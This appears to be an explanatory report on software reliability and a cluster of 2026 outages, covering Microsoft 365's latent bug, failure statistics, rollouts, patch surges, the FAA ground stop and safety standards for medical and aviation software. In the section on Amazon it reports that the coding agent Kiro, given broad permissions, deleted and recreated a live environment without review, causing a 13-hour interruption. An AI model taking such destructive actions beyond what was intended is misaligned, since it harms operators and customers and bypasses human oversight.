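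Suppose each request holds the same lock for 10 microseconds. The server can then handle at most 100,000 requests a second, however many cores (processing units) it has. If each core can handle 5,000 requests a second, an older 16-core machine reaches its own limit at 80,000, below the lock's limit. A 64-core machine could handle 320,000 without the lock, but the lock limits it to 100,000. Engineers who tested only on the 16-core machine would not see the problem.

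Delays grow before the server reaches that limit. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time a request takes to get through the lock is

T = s / (1 − u)

where s is the time each request holds the lock and u is the share of the time that the lock is busy. With s at 10 microseconds, T is 20 microseconds when the lock is busy half the time, 100 when it is busy 90% of the time and 1,000 at 99%. A server can therefore run well for months and then stall after a modest rise in traffic. The waiting requests also take up memory, and tasks that keep checking whether the lock is free use processor time. As Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, reported, the defect exhausted both.

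These figures are invented, but the pattern matches Microsoft's account of its tests. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reports that Charles Lamanna, who leads Microsoft's Copilot, agents and platform, said the contention was worse on newer machines with more cores, while load testing "tended to focus on our weaker hardware". ABP Live's *Microsoft Reveals What Triggered 20-Hour Outlook, Teams, Microsoft 365 Outage* (2026) reports that the test labs also used a different mix of traffic.

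### How the overload spread

Microsoft runs two gateway systems with different designs so that many services can switch from one to the other. At 01:07 UTC on November 12, Teams switched to the gateway that also served Exchange Online, which added load and changed the mix of traffic. Nearly 14% of that gateway's capacity was already offline. Over the following hours, a few servers failed in some regions, according to Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026). The outage began at 16:20 UTC, during peak traffic in the United States.

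When a server stopped responding, Microsoft's traffic system automatically sent its users to other servers. This normally keeps a service running, but here "the same amount of load was spread across fewer servers", as Lamanna wrote in the post quoted in Rediff's *Why Microsoft took so long to recover from massive outage*. Those servers had the same defect, and in less than two hours more than 80% were unresponsive.

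A simplified example shows why it took a combination of problems. Suppose 100 servers share 6,000 units of traffic, and the defect freezes any server that receives more than 80. Teams adds another 600 units, and maintenance removes 14 servers.

| Situation | Units per server | Servers that must freeze before the rest overload |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 60 | 26 |
| Teams traffic added | 66 | 18 |
| 14 servers offline | 70 | 12 |
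| Both | 77 | 4 |

Either problem alone leaves a comfortable margin. When both are present, losing four servers pushes the other 82 past 80 units each, and they all freeze.

Microsoft had also divided the gateway into thousands of capacity units to stop a failure from spreading. The barriers between these units failed because of "a separate issue", which Lamanna did not describe, according to iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*. That issue may also have been a latent defect. Engineers learn little about a barrier from months of normal use if no failure is large enough to test it.

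Teams, OneDrive and SharePoint recovered earlier than Exchange Online because they could move to the second gateway and Exchange Online could not. This fits the earlier argument that a different kind of safeguard is more useful than another copy of the same one.

### Why each repair took five steps

Microsoft first had to find out what was wrong. It blamed "elevated load" in its early updates, but by 19:20 UTC, three hours into the outage, engineers had established that total traffic had not risen. The remaining servers were overloaded because so many others were missing. Engineers exchanged more than 11,000 messages across 11 chats and struggled to form a clear picture, according to internal memos reported by Reuters and cited in Business Today's *Microsoft sets 1 hour recovery goal after historic outage*.

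Lamanna said Microsoft's usual methods, such as returning to the previous version or using a feature flag (a switch that turns off part of a program), could not quickly reverse a change that was several months old. Microsoft had presumably released other updates since then, and going back to the version from before July would have removed those too. Engineers instead wrote a new update that restored the faulty code's earlier behaviour. By 07:20 UTC on November 13, 15 hours after the outage began, they had reversed the change on part of the capacity.

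El Cronista lists the five steps that each server then needed:

1. Engineers took it out of service. Servers that came back without this protection met a backlog of waiting traffic and froze again.
2. They restarted it, because they could not update it in its frozen state.
3. They installed the patch.
4. They restarted it again so that it would run the new code.
5. They returned it to the pool of working servers.

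A single repaired server would have received far more traffic than it could handle, so engineers worked on large groups of servers, sometimes more than half a region at a time. Outlook India's *Microsoft Fixes Global Outage After Over 24 Hours* explains that mail servers outside Microsoft made this harder by repeatedly resending undelivered messages. Microsoft extended the period for resending messages from 24 to 48 hours and found no permanently lost business messages. The main disruption ended at 16:10 UTC on November 13, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*, and Microsoft declared the incident resolved 12 hours later.

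### Differences between Microsoft's reports

Microsoft's explanation changed during its investigation. During the outage, the company attributed the problem to an earlier "network capacity upgrade" that a recent network change had exposed. In the preliminary report, which customers received on November 15, it instead attributed the problem to the fix from July. Microsoft kept that explanation in the final report, but press accounts of the two reports differ on two other points.

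It is unclear why 14% of the capacity was offline. The preliminary report blamed "an unrelated issue from the previous day". El Cronista's account of the final report attributes it to maintenance, and Windows Central's *Microsoft reveals how a hidden software defect spiraled* (2026) calls the maintenance planned. Both explanations could be partly right, since Lamanna had said that the missing capacity was due to return "through routine maintenance and health processes". Servers might have failed on November 11 and still been waiting for repair the next day. The difference matters because a company can postpone planned maintenance, unlike an unexpected fault, when another service needs the capacity.

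The accounts also differ on where the servers failed. Lamanna's summary of the preliminary findings described a failure across Microsoft's fleet, with more than 80% of servers unresponsive at the worst point. El Cronista gives the same percentage for North America only. If that is correct, the worldwide share may have been lower. The wording on either point could also be the journalists' own.

### How much months without a failure can prove

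Microsoft ran the defective code worldwide for more than three months without a problem. That is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of r failures per hour. The probability that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−rn). This probability falls to 5% when rn is about 3, so after n hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is

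r ≤ 3/n

A system that has run for 100 days, or 2,400 hours, without failing could still fail once every 800 hours on average, or about every 33 days. Someone who began by treating every failure rate as equally likely should, after n hours without failure, put the chance of another t hours without failure at n/(n + t). After 100 days without failure, the chance of 100 more is only 50%.

Some life-critical systems must have no more than one dangerous failure per billion hours. To support that figure by testing alone, engineers would need about three billion hours without a failure, or roughly 342,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would shorten the test to 342 years. Butler and Finelli's objection to experiments on whether programs fail independently, mentioned earlier, also concerns failure rates this low.

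Running many copies of the software gives more evidence only about failures that affect one copy at a time. If 50,000 servers run for 100 days, they provide five million server-days of evidence about individual crashes, but only 100 days of evidence about an outage of the whole fleet, because all the servers experience the same traffic peaks and the same changes at the same time.

The bound also holds only if engineers notice every failure and conditions stay the same. At Microsoft, conditions changed. The months of good results came mostly from days when Teams was using the other gateway and more servers were available, so they revealed little about a peak with both problems at once.

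### Why every change weakens the evidence

Hours of successful operation are evidence about only one version of the software, so strictly speaking, the count restarts at zero after every change. If a team releases a new version every week, no version runs for more than 168 hours, and the bound never falls below one failure every 56 hours. With two releases a week, it never falls below one every 28 hours.

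This is too strict in practice, because most of the code stays the same. If engineers can show that a change cannot affect the part that opens a circuit breaker, the old evidence about that part still applies. A team with a large oversight gap may be unable to show this, so it has less reason to rely on its earlier tests. Changes outside the code, such as new hardware or a different mix of traffic, weaken the evidence in the same way.

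A team can count releases instead of hours. If 300 releases have gone out without a serious outage, the same rule gives an upper bound of 3/300, or 1% per release. This is often more useful for software that changes constantly, but it assumes the next releases will resemble the previous ones. If the team starts merging larger changes or hands more of the work to coding agents, its record may no longer apply.

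### What a staged rollout can catch

In a staged rollout, a few users get an update first, as a further test. Suppose an update contains a fault that freezes a server once per 10,000 server-days on average, and an operator with 50,000 servers tries the update on 100 of them for three days. That trial covers 300 server-days, so the expected number of freezes is 0.03, and the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − e^(−0.03), or about 3%. Once all 50,000 servers have the update, the fault causes about five freezes a day.

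| Stage | Server-days | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 servers for three days | 300 | 0.03 | 3% |
| 1,000 servers for three days | 3,000 | 0.3 | 26% |
| 10,000 servers for three days | 30,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 50,000 servers for one day | 50,000 | 5 | 99% |

The operator would probably see the fault by the third stage, when a fifth of the servers had the update. The operator would have to wait 300 days to have a 95% chance of seeing it on the first 100 servers. Someone must also recognise the failure as new, which is difficult if servers already sometimes freeze for other reasons.

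How much this matters depends on what the machines do. If five of a web company's 50,000 servers freeze each day, the company can restart them automatically and hardly inconvenience anyone, but infusion pumps freezing at the same rate could injure patients.

Operators cannot always wait for a long trial. According to the memos that Business Today describes, Microsoft wants urgent security fixes to go from detection to safe worldwide deployment within an hour, whereas an earlier fix took five to six days. Even a trial that used the whole hour on 1,000 servers would provide only about 42 server-days of evidence and have a 0.4% chance of revealing the fault in this example. Deploying after such a short trial may still be the better choice if attackers are already using the flaw. A short trial can also catch a serious fault that appears immediately on every machine.

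The system that controls the rollout can have latent defects too. In September 2020, many Microsoft customers could not sign in after an update went wrong. Microsoft normally sent such updates to a test group with no customer data, then to four more groups over several days. ZDNet's *Microsoft's Azure AD authentication outage* reports that a defect in the rollout system sent the update to all the groups at once. Engineers noticed a problem within five minutes, but the automatic rollback failed because the rollout system's data had been corrupted.

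### Faults that depend on load

The 3% figure assumes that the fault is equally likely on every server-day, which is not true of a fault that depends on load. In the example with 100 servers, a server freezes only when it receives more than 80 units of traffic. If no server in the trial receives more than 70, the trial has no chance of triggering the fault, even if the operator adds more servers or days at the same load.

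A small trial also cannot reproduce a cascade. If 100 of 50,000 servers have the update and one of them freezes, the other 49,999 easily absorb its traffic, and almost all of them still run the old code. The operator sees a single crash, which may look like a routine hardware fault. The redirected traffic can freeze one server after another only when most servers have the update.

Such a fault may stay hidden for a long time even after full deployment. Suppose a gateway loses a seventh of its capacity on 5% of days, and a large service switches to it on 2% of days. If these events are unrelated, they coincide about once in 1,000 days. Even if every such coincidence caused an outage, the fault would have about a 90% chance of surviving the first 100 days of use.

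Engineers can look for these faults by deliberately creating the conditions that trigger them. They can run load tests on the newest machines with a realistic mix of traffic, raise the load above the highest expected peak, and switch off some of the capacity while the load is that high. Such tests would have been much more likely to expose Microsoft's defect than more weeks of ordinary use. But they cover only the combinations that somebody thinks to try, which is one reason to use formal verification as well.

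Operators can also limit the harm from faults they have not found. Microsoft plans to divide its gateways into smaller zones and change how it redistributes traffic. It is also working on load shedding, which means turning away some requests so that servers can handle the rest. In the example, after four servers freeze, the other 82 can safely carry 6,560 of the 6,600 units of traffic. Turning away the remaining 40 units, or 0.6%, would prevent the collapse. But load shedding code also runs rarely, so engineers need to trigger it regularly to find out whether it works.

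## Which recent outages did AI contribute to?

AI probably contributed to at least two recent outages, although there is no evidence that AI-written code caused either. In December 2025, an Amazon coding agent reportedly deleted part of a cloud service. In November 2026, a network at the US National Security Agency (NSA) failed after staff patched a flaw that AI had helped to find, according to the Director of National Intelligence. The evidence that AI contributed to JPMorgan Chase's outage that week is weaker, and nobody has shown that it contributed to the ground stop that halted flights across the United States.

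AI could contribute to an outage by making the change that fails, or by finding a security flaw that people then patch in a hurry. Most claims that AI contributed to outages in November come from Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee and its incoming chair, and Jay Clayton, who oversees the US intelligence agencies as Director of National Intelligence.

| Outage | Possible AI role | Stated cause | Who alleges an AI role | Strength of evidence |
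|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025 | AI tool made the change | Misconfigured access controls | Unnamed insiders | Fairly strong that the agent was involved, disputed whether it was to blame |
| NSA internal network, November 17, 2026 | AI-found flaw forced the change | Routine maintenance | Clayton and Warner's office | Moderate: officials on the record, but no technical report |
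| JPMorgan Chase, November 16, 2026 | AI-found flaw forced the change | Software bug | Warner's office and unnamed sources | Weak: the purpose of the failed update is unknown |
| Apple, November 17, 2026 | AI-found flaw forced the change | Internal update | Warner | Weak: no details of the update |
| Air traffic ground stop, November 13, 2026 | None shown | Router installation and a faulty fibre line | Only general claims about the week's outages | None |
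| Microsoft 365, November 12, 2026 | None shown | Latent defect in a July fix | Only general claims about the week's outages | None |

### Amazon's Kiro agent

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported a 13-hour interruption at AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business. Engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to make certain changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment", according to Reuters' summary. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* attributes the information to four unnamed people. PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI* quotes one source as saying that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention" and that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

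Amazon published a reply blaming "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the event affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. It argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. According to The Decoder, Amazon also said that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that AI's involvement was "a coincidence".

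In its reply, Amazon does not deny that Kiro deleted the environment. The dispute is mainly over what counts as the cause. The engineer's role allowed too much access, the agent chose a destructive solution, and nobody stopped it. Changing any one of these would probably have prevented the outage. Amazon is right that excessive permissions are dangerous whoever uses them. But AI still contributed if a human engineer with the same permissions would have chosen a less drastic repair, and neither side has offered evidence on that.

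Afterwards, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which suggests it considered the lack of a second person's review part of the problem. It also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Amazon has an interest in clearing Kiro because it sells the tool. It has not published its internal report on the incident.

The Financial Times also reported a second AI-related outage. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". According to The Decoder, Amazon made a narrower denial, saying the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". Something may therefore have gone wrong inside the company without affecting customers.

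Amazon's retail business reportedly also had outages in early 2026. The reply about Kiro covers only AWS, so it isn't evidence for or against AI having contributed to the retail outages.

The 13-hour outage did little harm, and the cost-tracking service it took down is not critical infrastructure. An AI agent with the same freedom in a payment system could do far more harm.

### How AI-found flaws lead to rushed changes

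AI can also contribute to outages indirectly, by finding flaws that then need to be patched. In October 2026, AI helped to find serious flaws in the web programming language PHP. At least one could let attackers take control of a server remotely, according to Cyprus Mail's *NSA hit by outage as US tech disruptions mount* (2026). Head Topics' *Recent Tech Outages Linked to Surge in Software Patches, Experts Say* reports that security experts urged users to update, and that updating caused some limited outages and delays. In November, the company Calif said it had used AI to help find a bug in Java, another widely used language, and US authorities urged organisations to install the patch for it.

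Operators hurry to install patches partly because attackers can compare the old code with the new, work out what the flaw was and attack anyone who has not updated. Google warned in November that attackers now use AI to automate all of this, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’*.

The patches are risky because they often change components that many other programs depend on. Yuval Itzchakov, co-founder of a security company, told Reuters that emergency patches go into core systems "within hours, often without the full testing cycle" (The Business Times, *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say*, 2026). Amit Shah, another technology executive, said the person approving a patch sees a recommendation, "not the systems it touches" (Forlini, *'A failure of implementation'*, 2026).

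Several counts show how quickly the work has grown:

- Microsoft's October update fixed about 1,400 flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier, according to the Wall Street Journal figures in Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*.
- Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. The security company Qualys supplied this count for Khaleej Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages* (2026).
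- The US national database of flaws gained more than 17,000 entries in October, about four times as many as in October 2025, according to eju.tv's *Los bancos se apresuran a blindarse por temor a una oleada* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report.

The multiples for Microsoft differ mostly because they are based on different earlier totals. The company fixed about 170 flaws in October 2025, while Qualys's figure implies about 60 in November. Using a single month as the baseline can therefore make the surge look much larger or smaller.

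There are also more flaws than changes, since one update can fix hundreds of them. Combining fixes saves installation work, but a large update is harder to test. If it causes a failure, the operator may have to remove all the fixes to get rid of the faulty one.

Attackers exploit only a small share of the flaws. VulnCheck, which tracks software flaws, counted about 100,000 new CVEs in 2026 and found that attackers had exploited 1,363, or about 1.4%. The true share may be higher because some attacks go unnoticed and attackers have had little time to exploit the newest flaws. Still, the low figure suggests that an operator who treats every flaw as an emergency will make many rushed changes for little benefit.

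Banks have responded by adding staff. Bank of America disclosed in October that it had hired 1,000 contractors, in addition to 3,000 of its own employees, to patch flaws found by Mythos, an Anthropic model. Contractors can install and test patches, but they are unlikely to know why an old payment system works as it does, and the staff who did know may already have left. Bill Woodcock of Packet Clearing House, a non-profit that supports internet infrastructure, told Bloomberg that the loss of skilled technology workers had left many companies fragile.

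### Patch now or test first?

An operator that installs a patch without testing it risks an outage. If it tests first, attackers have longer to use the flaw. Testing first is the better choice if

(p₁ − p₂) × O > h × T × B

where p₁ and p₂ are the chances that the patch causes an outage without and with testing, O is the cost of an outage, h is the daily chance of a successful attack through the flaw, T is the number of days that testing takes and B is the cost of a break-in.

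Suppose a bank estimates that an untested patch has a 2% chance of causing a $10 million outage, and that five days of testing would reduce the chance to 0.5%. Testing would then reduce outage losses by $150,000 on average, but it would leave the system unpatched for those five days. If a break-in would cost $200 million, testing is worthwhile only when the daily chance of a break-in is below 0.015%.

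For a typical flaw, the decision is close. If there is a 1.4% chance that attackers use the flaw and, if they do, a 1% chance each day that they break into this bank, the daily risk is 0.014%. Waiting five days costs $140,000 on average, almost as much as testing saves. But if the bank knows that attackers are already using the flaw, the daily risk rises to 1% and the average cost of waiting rises to $10 million, so the bank should patch immediately. If attackers cannot reach the affected computer, the bank should test first.

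These figures are invented, but they show why information about each flaw is so valuable and how a surge can cause outages even if the bank makes every decision correctly. If each untested patch has a 2% chance of causing an outage, 100 of them have an 87% chance of causing at least one. Testing them all would lower that chance to 39%. These calculations assume that patches fail independently, but patches installed together can interfere with one another.

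Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, a non-profit, told Forlini that the current wave of discoveries and patches should rise to a peak and then fall as companies repair their old code. He compared it to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is disruptive but better than letting it collapse. Warner also expects more outages at first and safer systems in the end, according to WTVR's *Warner on recent tech outages*.

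This is plausible for old code, which contains a limited number of flaws. The total also depends on how many flaws new code adds, and the AI-written commits in Liu and colleagues' study added more security problems than they removed. Stronger AI models may also find flaws that earlier ones missed, so there could be several peaks. Microsoft fixed fewer flaws in November than in October, but two monthly figures from different sources are too little evidence that the surge has begun to pass.

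### What failed at JPMorgan?

JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, had trouble processing transactions on Monday, November 16. The bank blamed "a software bug in on-premise hardware systems" (computers it runs itself) and said there was no evidence of a cyberattack, according to The Business Times' *JPMorgan Chase bank reports ‘software bug’ is disrupting transactions*. Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage* reports that an FBI official linked the problem to software the bank had released earlier that day. According to Bloomberg, as relayed by eju.tv, the release was a failed update to the bank's mainframes, its large central computers, and the bank had to withdraw the update.

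This is good evidence that a software change caused the outage, but it is less clear that the change was a security patch. A spokesperson for Warner's office told Forlini that botched patches were linked to the "banking outages". The Washington Sun reported that Wall Street executives and the NSA had privately given members of Congress the same explanation. The report relied on three unnamed sources, and Stanciuc notes that her publication had not verified it. Warner said he had spoken to cyber experts at JPMorgan, Apple and the NSA, according to WVTF's *Sen. Mark Warner doesn't believe rogue AI or a foreign actors are* (2026). All three accounts may come from the same few conversations, so they can't be counted as independent confirmations.

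The bank's public explanation does not mention a patch or an AI-found flaw. Jonathan Gould, who heads the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the US regulator of national banks, called the outage "an isolated incident". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent came closer to Warner's view. Asked about the banks in an interview, he compared security patches to a vaccine that leaves a sore arm but improves immunity, according to Radar Online's *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent Defends Bank Resilience After Outages* (2026).

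These statements could all be true, since a security patch can contain a bug and the resulting failure can be isolated, meaning no other bank's computers had it. But banks also release software to add features, meet new rules or replace old equipment. Without knowing the purpose of JPMorgan's update, outsiders cannot tell whether AI had anything to do with it. The OCC planned a closer investigation, which could answer this if the regulator publishes its findings.

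Several banks probably didn't fail separately, either. Forlini lists Bank of America and Wells Fargo among the banks that suffered outages that week. But a payment needs working systems at both ends, so customers of those banks who sent money to Chase accounts would also have seen delays, as JPMorgan explained in Boston 25 News' *What to know about the online banking delays affecting major US banks*. Zelle, a payment service that many US banks share, said its own network was working normally.

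Transactions were posting normally again by Monday evening. JPMorgan could recover quickly because the faulty change was new and the bank could withdraw it, whereas Microsoft had to undo one several months old. Three days later, JPMorgan disclosed a cyberattack on some of its vendors but said the attack had "no connection" to Monday's disruption, according to The Business Times' *JPMorgan, Visa, Mastercard say third-party vendors targeted in cyberattack*.

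### What failed at the NSA?

The NSA's outage came the next day and affected NSANet, an internal network for classified information with no connection to the public internet. The agency described a "temporary degradation" during scheduled routine maintenance and said its most important functions kept working. IANS's *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far* notes that the NSA did not attribute the disruption to AI.

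Clayton was more specific in a television interview on the day of the outage, blaming patches for the PHP flaws. He said some systems were "not coming back as expected" after an upgrade, and handoffs between systems were also failing. Warner's office gave Forlini a similar explanation. The evidence is stronger than in the JPMorgan case because an official with access to the agency blamed faulty patches on the record, but neither he nor the NSA has published technical findings.

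Clayton's explanation and the agency's could both be true, because NSA staff could have installed the PHP patch during maintenance they had already scheduled. In that case, the AI-found flaw prompted the change, but the work may not have been especially rushed. Staff also had less reason to hurry than they would with a public website, since outside attackers cannot reach NSANet over the internet, though they might still get in through a spy or an infected device.

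A day after the interview, Clayton told a House committee that the week's failures were "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes", as quoted in ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities*. When asked whether five outages in one week were a coincidence, he said his gut feeling was that they were. But according to a post reproduced in Townhall's *Fox News' Laura Ingraham Couldn't Believe We Have No Cybersecurity Czar* (2026), he called a major PHP patch the catalyst for the outages. He may have meant that the patches created similar problems in separate organisations. If he meant that one patch caused all the outages, that would contradict his testimony.

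The officials also had reasons to prefer particular explanations. The administration wanted to reassure the public, and Warner was promoting a bill to regulate AI. He called his assessment preliminary, and his statement gave no technical details about any of the systems.

### The air traffic ground stop

Apart from Microsoft's outage, the November 13 ground stop has the most detailed public explanation of any outage that week, and that explanation does not involve AI. At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, radar and communications became unstable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude flights. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures nationwide, and traffic resumed at 8:15 p.m. The agency counted about 12,462 cancelled flights but cautioned that the ground stop had not directly caused all of them (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief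 grilling*).

FAA administrator Bryan Bedford described the agency's preliminary findings to a House committee on December 1. A technician from the contractor L3Harris tried to install a new router in El Dorado, Arkansas, on October 21 but failed. He tried again on November 13, but the main fibre-optic line had a fault he did not know about, and the router could not configure itself properly. According to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*, Bedford said the technician "ultimately forced it through". This flooded a backup copper line with messages, and the flood spread across the network. The FAA measured roughly 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds.

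The companies involved emphasized other causes. The day before the hearing, L3Harris said that two types of router were incompatible and that a recent change from copper to fibre had made the problem worse. It asked the manufacturer, Juniper, to modify the software. Juniper had said in November that its router "functioned as it was configured by the installer". Each company had a commercial reason to blame something outside its own work, and the FAA was still evaluating its findings.

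None of these explanations involves AI. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the FAA's AI tool played no role. Even Warner, who blamed AI-found flaws for other outages, attributed the ground stop to physical upgrades.

The incident shows how an oversight gap can arise without AI. Nobody involved foresaw that one router at a remote site could disrupt most of the country's control centres. MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026) reports that even Bedford was surprised. The failed attempt in October was a warning, but the technician did not know about the fibre fault when he tried again.

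The FAA was also introducing the new equipment gradually. L3Harris told lawmakers that 400 upgraded routers were in place but only 69 were operating. The gradual rollout offered little protection because one component could overload the rest of the network.

In 2009, long before coding agents, a technician from Harris, a predecessor of L3Harris, set up a router incorrectly and caused an outage that delayed 820 flights. A timeline in eWeek's *FAA Issues Post-Mortem Report on Flight-Plan System Failure*, apparently of the same incident, shows that the fault appeared eight minutes after technicians began replacing a router. They took about three hours to isolate it, partly because an alarm for overloaded processors had not worked.

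### Did the outages have a common cause?

The Microsoft, air traffic, JPMorgan, Apple and NSA failures all came within six days. So did a sign-in problem at Marriott and a failure at United Airlines that delayed about 150 flights. T.J. Marlin, who runs Guardrail Technologies, told the Los Angeles Times that coincidence across so many critical systems was "statistically improbable". Herbert Lin, a cyber policy researcher at Stanford University, thought it "very unlikely" that a common agent was behind the failures but would not rule it out.

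Whether the cluster is improbable depends on how often such outages normally happen. If they occur independently at a constant average rate, the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counting random events, gives the chance of six or more in one week:

| Average number of outages per week | Chance of six or more in a given week | Chance of at least one such week in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001% | 0.07% |
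| 1 | 0.06% | 3% |
| 2 | 1.7% | 58% |

Marlin's claim is hard to assess because he didn't say how often outages normally happen. A cluster like this would be remarkable if the normal rate were one every two weeks, but it would happen in most years if the rate were two a week. The rate also depends on which failures count, and people find more outages once they are looking for them. The Microsoft outage and the ground stop would have made headlines at any time, but a sign-in problem at a hotel company might have gone almost unnoticed in a quieter week.

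Even an unusual cluster would not show that the outages shared an immediate cause, such as one attacker or one faulty product, and the published explanations suggest they did not. The FAA's trouble started with a router in Arkansas, JPMorgan's with an update to its own computers, and Microsoft's with a defect from July. Investigators have named no shared component, and officials and companies have repeatedly said they found no sign of a cyberattack. Marcus Rogers, who directs a cyber forensics laboratory at Purdue University, questioned how companies could rule out an attack while also saying they did not know what had gone wrong. His objection was stronger before the FAA and Microsoft published detailed accounts.

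A more plausible link is that the pressure to patch led many organisations to make more changes, each of which could fail for its own reasons. In the table above, doubling the average from one outage a week to two raises the chance of seeing such a cluster within a year from 3% to 58%. If that happened, Secretary of State Marco Rubio would be right that the failures were distinct, even though they had something in common, as Warner said. It would also explain how officials could deny any connection while blaming patches for some of the disruption.

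The patch surge may explain the NSA's outage and possibly those at JPMorgan and Apple, but it does not explain the ground stop, which followed work on a telecoms line. There is also no evidence that it explains the Microsoft outage. These two disruptions had the widest reported effects. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News she was "fairly confident" that the outages resulted mainly from the push to fix newly found flaws. Vasant Dhar, a data scientist at New York University, said "no one has fully explained anything" when asked the same question.

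Operators' change records could test the patch explanation better than a count of headlines. If the explanation is right, operators should have had to withdraw a larger share of their updates, or at least a larger number, after the PHP patches, and the failed updates should include many security fixes that skipped normal testing. If failures rose just as much among organisations that had few urgent patches to install, something else was probably responsible.

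## How do medical devices and transport control software changes?

Makers of medical devices, aircraft and cars must gather evidence that a software change is safe before they deploy it, and they need more evidence when a failure could do more harm. None of the main standards bans AI-written code. The required tests, records and independent checks slow changes and catch many faults. They do less to ensure that anyone understands the code, because auditors mostly see documents and test results, and AI can now write many of those documents.

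| Sector | Main rules | Strictest class | Evidence needed for a change | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | IEC 62304 and national rules | Class C | Analysis of new risks, repeated tests | The maker, plus the regulator for significant changes |
| Aircraft | DO-178C | Level A | Links from each requirement to code and tests, full test coverage | A second person at the maker, then the aviation authority |
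| Cars | ISO 26262 and UN R156 | ASIL D | Analysis of the change's effects, proof that it installs safely | An independent assessor, plus the approval authority if the change affects an approved function |

### How much AI-written code is in these products?

Most figures come from vendor surveys of teams that write embedded software, the software built into devices. RunSafe Security, which sells protection for such software, surveyed more than 200 specialists in the US, UK and Germany (Cox, 2025, *New RunSafe Security Report*). Smart Industry's *AI is well out of experimental stages and into embedded operational reality* reports that 80.5% used AI tools in development and 83.5% had put AI-generated code into production. The second figure is higher, so some respondents must have stopped using the tools, counted other people's code or answered imprecisely.

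Black Duck, which sells tools that scan code, surveyed over 750 developers in 2025 and found that 89% of teams used AI coding assistants. A quarter of the organisations prohibited them, but 75% of those (about 19% of all the organisations) admitted that developers used them anyway. Hidden use is a particular problem in regulated work, because the records will not show which code AI wrote.

Qt Group, a maker of development tools, claims in its marketing that some medical device makers that once ruled out AI now set targets for the share of approved code it must generate, but offers no data for this. The vendors' headline figures also do not separate code that controls a brake or a drug pump from code for menus, tests or internal tools.

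There is less academic evidence. *Agentic Pipelines in Embedded Software Engineering* (Sun and Staron, 2026) draws on interviews with senior engineers at four companies and identifies 14 challenges in using AI. Safety rules depend on determinism (the same input always gives the same result) and traceability (each piece of code can be linked to the reason for it). AI output can undermine both, according to *The close future of software engineering*, a summary of the study.

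### Safety classes for medical software

Under IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, manufacturers classify software by the harm it could do. Because there is no agreed way to estimate how likely software is to fail, they assume that it will and then consider whether anything outside the software would protect the patient.

| Class | Worst harm once outside safeguards have acted | Main work required |
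|---|---|---|
| A | No unacceptable risk | Written requirements, system tests, change control |
| B | Non-serious injury | Also an overall design, and tests of the parts and how they fit together |
| C | Serious injury or death | Also a detailed design for each part |

The manufacturer must approve a change request before changing the software, work out whether the change could create a hazard or weaken a safeguard, and repeat any tests the change affects. The person doing this analysis has to understand the device to do it well, but the standard does not require the manufacturer to test whether that person can explain the code.

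IEC 62304 also has a category called software of unknown provenance, which covers ready-made components and older code that lacks adequate development records. The manufacturer has to consider how faults in such software could harm patients. Code written by an AI agent with no record of the reasons behind it presents much the same problem, even if the manufacturer classifies the code as its own.

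### Therac-25

Reused software can carry a fault into a new design, as happened with the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. It gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, and at least three died as a result. Nancy Leveson, who had also worked on the 1986 experiment on separately written programs, later investigated the accidents with Clark Turner.

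The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To produce X-rays, it fired an electron beam at a metal target, using a beam about 100 times stronger than the one for electron treatment. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. If the machine fired the strong beam without the target in place, the patient received a huge dose.

That happened in Tyler, Texas, in 1986. The operator typed "x" for X-rays by mistake, moved the cursor back and changed it to "e" for electrons. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and for most of that time the software did not detect changes to the treatment. An experienced operator could finish the correction within those eight seconds. The turntable then moved to the electron position while the beam kept its X-ray settings, and the screen showed the corrected treatment. Someone who typed slowly would never trigger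 the fault, which made it hard to reproduce.

The company had reused software from earlier machines, and the Therac-20 had the same fault. But the Therac-20 also had hardware interlocks, separate circuits that stopped the beam if the equipment was in the wrong position. When the fault occurred there, the machine blew a fuse and nobody was hurt. The old code's good safety record had depended on these interlocks, but the designers of the Therac-25 left out many of them and relied on software instead.

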